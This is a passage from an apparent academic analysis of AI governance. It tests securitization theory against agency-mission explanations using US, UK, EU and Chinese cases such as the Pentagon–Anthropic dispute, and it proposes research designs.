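| | European Union | United States | China |
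|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generation/synthesis" of content (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | "health" (0.517), "security" (0.319) | "robustness" (0.383), "reliability" (0.342) | "stability" (0.242), "evaluation" (0.226) |

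The paper concludes from these results that the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, the United States as an engineering system whose failures each sector has to manage, and China as part of the social infrastructure, which the state must keep stable.

The evidence for these three conclusions is very uneven. The window moves one term at a time, so a single mention of a word normally falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" is in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, so it appears there only once, as does "reliability". The main American result therefore rests on one mention each of two words near "safety". "Robustness" appears 31 times in the EU's texts, so it is hardly a distinctively American concern. The European result is much firmer, because "health" appears 83 times and nearly three quarters of the windows that contain it also contain "safety". "Stability"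 appears about nine times in the Chinese texts, almost always near *anquan*.

The centrality scores have a similar problem. "Finance" has one of the highest eigenvector scores in the American network, although it appears only six times. Words that often appear in the same list raise one another's scores, so a repeated list of sectors such as education, employment and finance could explain the high score.

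The texts also differ in kind. The AI Act sets up a certification system, so it naturally mentions certifiers and technical documents. The United States had no comparable law. In the Chinese network, "add", "identifier" and "content" score highly, which looks like the effect of rules on labelling AI-generated material. It would be fairer to compare laws with laws and strategies with strategies.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, partway through the period studied. Guo and Zhang attribute the American pattern to a lasting "market-liberal logic", so Trump's June 2026 order should show a similar pattern. If terms such as "classified" and "cyber" replaced "privacy" and "rights", the study would have captured one administration's priorities rather than a national way of governing.

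A further difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which English texts can keep apart. Guo and Zhang treat the double meaning as evidence that the Chinese state merges the two ideas, but anyone writing in Chinese would normally use the same word for both. A Chinese translator could even give AISI the same name before and after it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* a "super-node" that holds the Chinese network together, but it links to only 14 of 49 other terms (a degree centrality of 0.286), and "safety" has the same score in the European and American networks.

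The German version of the AI Act could be used to test how much of the Chinese result comes from language. It has the same legal force as the English version, and the German word *Sicherheit*, like *anquan*, means both safety and security. If *Sicherheit* had the same kinds of neighbours as *anquan*, vocabulary would explain much of the Chinese result. If it stayed close to the German word for health, the difference between the governments would probably be real.

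*Anquan* also covers more than social order. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's AI safety institute calling AI governance "vital to the future of humanity", and notes that three scientists in its leadership have expressed concern about AI's deadly potential. MIRI, an American research group that campaigns for international limits on AI, has a reason to look for such statements. But a Chinese scientist who worries that a model could escape human control has the same concern as a colleague at AISI.

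The claim that the three governments regulate different things is therefore too strong. Countries certify aircraft under different laws and can still recognize one another's certificates. China and the United States could also run the same hacking test on the same model, even if one calls the result a matter of stability and the other a matter of reliability. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that a government may learn little of what it wants to know from approval under another system. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts describe an ideal and that officials may act differently.

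### Whole countries and single agencies

That study attributes "institutional logics" to whole jurisdictions, while the mission argument concerns single agencies and predicts disagreement within a government. Both explanations fit the EU, where a Commission built around a common market wrote about AI as a product. But the Commission's legal powers explain this equally well. It would have had to write a law about products even if it had mainly feared AI as a weapon, because that is the kind of law the treaties let it propose. Mügge's findings also suggest that a mission only partly shields an agency from outside pressure, since security reasoning reached the AI Act even though the Commission had tried to exclude military matters.

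China's local governments behaved much as the mission argument would predict. Economic growth was a large part of their job, and they interpreted a plan about national strength as a plan for new industries. But Xi accused officials of chasing ambitious projects to win promotion, and personal ambition would have had the same effect as a sense of mission.

A better test would compare how China's planning agency and its internet regulator describe the same model. If an agency's mission shapes how it frames AI, the planners should stress the model's industrial uses and the regulator its political content. Since both write in Chinese and answer to the same party, neither translation nor the type of government could explain a difference. To choose other agencies to compare, researchers could use an overview by the Dutch research centre LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) of the Chinese bodies that influence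 AI policy and the tools they have.

In Saudi Arabia one agency, SDAIA, does several of these jobs. It wrote the ethics principles and leads the national AI strategy, which the law firm King & Spalding describes as covering economic growth and public-sector efficiency as well as data sovereignty and security. The mission argument predicts that SDAIA will neglect the harm that AI surveillance does to residents, because an agency that has to make the country a world leader in AI has little reason to look for it. But the rulers may want the surveillance, in which case they could overrule any agency that objected, whatever its mission.

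## Testing the two theories against each other and against rival explanations

Securitization theory and the mission argument are hard to separate because security agencies use security language. When a government starts to call AI a security issue, it often hands the subject to an intelligence or defence agency at about the same time. If that agency then concentrates on hacking and classifies its results, the cause could be the new label, as in securitization theory, or the agency's view of its job, as in the mission argument.

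The idea of a securitizing actor adds to the difficulty. Floyd (2018) points out in *Collective securitisation in the EU* that names such as "the United States" are shorthand, because many departments make security policy and are torn between "vested interests and genuine commitment". The claim that the United States securitized AI therefore already includes the agencies' missions.

Researchers can tell the theories apart only when the label and the lead agency change separately. The label is how officials publicly present the subject, and an office's name is only one part of it.

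| What changes | Securitization theory predicts | The mission argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | Officials turn to different risks and accept stronger measures | Little change, because the same people do the work |
| Only the lead agency | Little change, because AI counts as a security issue as much as before | Officials turn to the risks the new agency's staff know, and use its usual tools |
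| Both | Change | Change |
| Neither | No change | No change |

If priorities shift while the label and the agency stay the same, something else must have caused the shift. The two theories' predictions also become harder to tell apart over time, because officials who accept a new label will eventually hire different people, who bring a different sense of the job. The label's own effect should therefore be clearest in the first months, before many staff have changed.

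### Where the known cases fall

| | Lead agency stays | Lead agency changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Label changes** | UK renaming, February 2025; US renaming, June 2025 (weak) | US shift, June 2026 |
| **Label stays** | AISI before its renaming | No clear case; AISI's move to the Cabinet Office comes closest |

Britain's renaming of AISI is the best test of whether the label changes an agency's work. AISI added a team on criminal misuse and dropped its focus on bias, as securitization theory would predict, but it continued its work on persuasion and loss of control and gained no exceptional powers. On balance, this favours agency mission as the explanation. The test was weak, though, because the minister who changed the name also said the work would stay the same.

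The American renaming of 2025 is such a weak case that it hardly belongs in the table. CAISI's new name did not include the word "security", Lutnick's statement was ambiguous about it, and the centre had already been testing for national security risks under its old name. It is unclear whether the label became stronger, weaker or just different. A new administration had also taken office less than five months earlier.

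In June 2026 the lead passed from CAISI to the NSA and two other bodies while the president's order described advanced AI as a national security matter. The order's focus on hacking fits both theories. But Trump signed that limit into the order before the NSA had run any tests under it, so the agency's habits can explain the limit only if its officials influenced the drafting. One could also argue that the label hardly changed, since CAISI's tasks had referred to national security for a year. The case would then belong in the bottom right cell and support the mission theory, so the table depends too much on one judgement to settle much.

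The bottom left cell is a reason for caution about the others, because AISI's published work had already become narrower than its founding document promised before either theory's main cause changed. The institute still had its original name and department. When it later moved to the Cabinet Office, it remained a single institute, so the mission argument predicts little immediate effect from the move. To fill that cell properly, a government would have to give the same testing work, under the same description, to a different group of people.

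### Two security bodies under one label

The dispute over Anthropic allows a comparison within a single department. The NSA kept using Mythos although its parent department had banned the company. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had authorized the continued use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), and the government was finalizing a classified contract. By June the NSA was bringing in about six Anthropic engineers to help it use the model, as Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) relayed.

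The NSA and the department's leaders both treat AI as a matter of national security. If that label decided how officials behave, the two should have treated Anthropic alike, but they reached opposite conclusions. Their different jobs explain the disagreement better. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that NSA officials argued they would find it much harder to repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems without Mythos. They were also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Hegseth was thinking about weapons, and he compared Anthropic with Raytheon, which does not tell the military how to use its missiles.

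Anthropic's limits also restricted the NSA less. The law bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States, so both were comfortable with contract terms that keep AI models away from Americans' data. Their legal mandate explains this rather than their mission, although in this case both would lead to the same position.

The mission argument explains why the NSA rejected Hegseth's claim while the Air Force passed it on to contractors. Securitization theory allows for failed moves, so a defender could describe the NSA as an audience that rejected the claim, but the theory doesn't explain why the two agencies responded differently.

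Other facts complicate the test. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia chips that the classified networks lacked, whereas Mythos could also run on older chips, and OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA. The agency may have kept Mythos partly because it had no good substitute. Other agencies wanted it too. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies across the government pressing for new AI tools. If offices with very different missions all want the same model, the model's ability is the simpler explanation.

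It is also doubtful that the department held the view Hegseth announced. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department's counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the disputed limits were already in force. The department had not identified any supply chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026. The NSA may therefore have been keeping to the department's settled view while the department's political leaders departed from it.

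The mission argument explains what an agency wants much better than it explains whether the agency gets it. The NSA's partial loss of access to Mythos 5 in June, reported in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), therefore does not count against the argument.

### Rival explanations

The strongest rival explanation is that officials were responding to AI becoming much better at hacking. This explains why they acted in April and why the June threshold covers hacking. A comparison with the 1990s also supports it. *'Securitization' revisited* reports that American officials made many securitizing moves about cyberattacks in that decade but rarely called for extraordinary measures, and such measures remained rare afterwards. Officials used the language of security threats without the kind of event that would have justified it. In 2026 the president's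 language was mild, but Mythos had demonstrated its hacking ability, and authority shifted within two months.

Mythos's hacking ability does not explain who took charge. Britain faced the same model, but Axios reported that in April its signals-intelligence agency had access through AISI, a civilian institute. Hacking ability also cannot explain the original designation of Anthropic, which came more than a month before the company announced Mythos.

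The leap in biology imagined in Horizon's guide would distinguish this explanation from both theories. If ability determines which agency leads, the offices that handle biological incidents should take the lead. Securitization theory predicts that security agencies would keep control regardless of how much biology they know, and the mission argument predicts that the NSA would keep stressing hacking even if it were formally in charge. Officials have told companies that the government's reviews will cover biological weapons, so the choice of who runs those tests will provide evidence even before such a leap.

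Party ideology explains the treatment of Anthropic better than it explains the June order. When Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, he called it a "radical left, woke company". In May the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic might cut off its services because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But by late April the White House was already drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation, Axios reported. The company's politics had not changed in those two months. A supplier with close Republican ties that insisted on the same two limits would test the ideological explanation. If the limits worry the department, it can be expected to designate that supplier too, but if politics matters more, the two sides will probably find a compromise.

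Researchers can study the same question among voters. In *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, bin Oslan (2025) gave 3,281 Americans accounts of a possible conflict with China to learn whether people accept limits on civil liberties when their own party recommends them. A similar experiment could attribute the same warning about AI to a Democrat for some respondents and to a Republican for others.

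Industry lobbying has also overridden the security label. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of the last AI chips it could still offer in China. That July, after Nvidia's chief executive met Trump in the Oval Office, the president allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue, although officials had treated them as a national security threat. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that some AI developers have made sizable donations to Trump or projects linked to him while seeking exemptions from regulation. To test how far lobbying explains the rules on AI models, researchers could compare successive drafts with records of company meetings. If a rule softens after a developer objects, and officials have received no new test results or intelligence between drafts, lobbying is a better explanation than either theory.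 Researchers could start with the shortening of the proposed review from 90 days to 30.

Rivalry with China is harder to separate from securitization, because China is the threat American officials name most often. If rivalry drives policy, Washington should be strictest with Chinese technology. Yet the government's first use of export controls on AI models hit an American company, as the former Biden official Chris McGuire complained, and its voluntary reviews exempt open models, including many Chinese ones. Rivalry is therefore a better explanation for resistance to rules than for the rules themselves. If it drives policy, officials should also shorten or drop reviews when Chinese models catch up and tolerate more delay when the American lead grows. Neither securitization theory nor the mission argument predicts this pattern.

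The court record contains unusually good evidence of a personal contest. Department rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess a supply chain risk, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote this assessment while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, which followed two business days later. The day after the department finalized the designation, Michael emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. The district court took this as further evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. But the appeals court found "ample support" for the separate designation under another statute, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

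A change of personnel would help test whether the ban came from a personal quarrel. If successors to Hegseth and Michael kept it, the department's mission or a real concern about reliability would be a more plausible explanation. If they dropped it within weeks and Anthropic's terms had not changed, the quarrel was probably personal. The same test applies to the Treasury, whose large role in AI may not continue after Bessent leaves.

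### What the methods can establish

Securitization research has produced more theory than evidence. In *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, Baele and Jalea (2023) reviewed 171 articles published in 15 international relations journals between 1995 and 2020. They classed 89 as primarily theoretical and 10 as primarily empirical. Of the 82 articles with empirical content, 48 had a method they could identify, and 13 fully explained and justified it. Only three used quantitative methods. The sample leaves out books and specialist journals, which may contain more empirical work, and it ends before most of the research on AI. But Baele and Jalea think the gap is too large for the choice of journals to explain.

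Research on AI has relied mostly on discourse analysis, word counts and case narratives. Discourse analysis, as in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, is good at showing how officials justify a measure, but it cannot show that they would have acted differently if they had used other words. Word counts are easier to repeat but have the same limit. Baele co-wrote a study of Covid-19 speeches, which found that securitizing language was more intense in Britain, where it centred on saving lives, than in the United States, where it centred on war. Security language therefore need not rely on military metaphors, but the study does not show which country's speeches had more effect.

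Case narratives come closer to showing causes because they follow decisions over time. Narratives about 2026 depend heavily on anonymous officials who were often parties to the dispute, and even named sources can mislead. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told a journalist at *The Economist* that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized test of internal networks. A researcher who relied on Warner's account would have badly misjudged what frightened the government.

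Critics also charge that securitization theory has no method for establishing cause. This is partly right, because researchers who treat a policy change as the sign of securitization cannot also say that securitization caused it. The mission argument can become circular in the same way. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka add that scholars still have not agreed whether an audience must accept the diagnosis, the remedy or both. Two researchers can therefore study the same events and disagree about whether securitization happened.

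In *Securitization as a causal mechanism*, Guzzini (2011) argues that the Copenhagen School left its explanatory status implicit, and that in practice its researchers already rely on causal mechanisms, meaning processes that lead from one event to another. DIIS's *Re-interpreting the Copenhagen School of Security Studies*, a short summary of his article, places such mechanisms between general laws and mere description. In this view, securitization runs in some circumstances and stalls in others, so it need not always produce exceptional measures, and a researcher has to find evidence that it ran.

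Researchers usually look for that evidence through *process-tracing*. For the June order, they would need to show that officials learned of Anthropic's warning, that it changed what they believed, and that the new belief led them to support the order. The published record is fairly good on Bessent, who took the warning to Wiles, and poor on Trump. Process-tracing explains single cases in detail, but its explanations tend to be too complicated to apply to other cases.

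Comparing cases can help rule out rival explanations. Curley and Herington studied how Vietnam and Indonesia responded to avian flu. Vietnam's central government securitized the disease successfully, while in Indonesia local administrations repeatedly frustrated national leaders' attempts to do the same. The disease was the same, so its severity alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the two governments also had different incentives, but research on AI rarely makes even this kind of comparison.

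### A better study

Researchers could measure what AI offices do before and after a change of label or lead agency, and compare those offices with similar ones where neither changed. They would need data on budgets, staff hours, new staff's previous employers, and the topics of publications and tests for several years before and after the change. Two people should sort the topics independently, using texts with the office's name and the date removed.

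The basic calculation is simple. For a given measure, *R* is the value at the office that changed and *C* the value at the comparison office:

estimated effect = (R after − R before) − (C after − C before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a renamed institute cuts the share of staff time it spends on diffuse harms from 20% to 10%, while a comparable institute that kept its name goes from 20% to 16%. The estimated effect of the renaming is −10 − (−4), or a fall of 6 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Monthly figures from before the renaming would show whether the shares had been moving together, and whether the renamed institute had already started to narrow its work, as AISI apparently did.

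The test would need more than one comparison office. NIST's other laboratories have the same president and parent department as CAISI, so comparing them with CAISI would help remove the effects of party and budget. A foreign institute that kept "safety" in its name would face the same advances in AI under a different government. For the June 2026 shift, AISI is a natural comparison because Britain also had access to Mythos. The timing of any change would also help distinguish the theories, since the effect of a label should appear quickly, whereas a change in mission should follow hiring.

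Secrecy is the main practical obstacle to testing the theories. If officials have told CAISI to publish less, researchers who count its publications would wrongly conclude that it is neglecting subjects it studies in secret. Auditors with security clearances could count CAISI's tests by subject and release only the totals.

There have also been very few renamings and transfers, so even good records could not rule out coincidence. An experiment with officials could provide stronger evidence. Researchers would send staff at several agencies the same test report on a frontier model. Half of the staff at each agency, chosen at random, would get an introduction that presents AI as a national security threat, and the others would get a neutral one. Each person would then divide a fixed budget among the risks in the report. Comparing the two groups within each agency would measure the effect of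 the security label, and comparing agencies whose staff had read the same introduction would measure the combined effect of mission and recruitment. Intelligence agencies might refuse to take part, and officials may be more even-handed with an imaginary budget than with their own.
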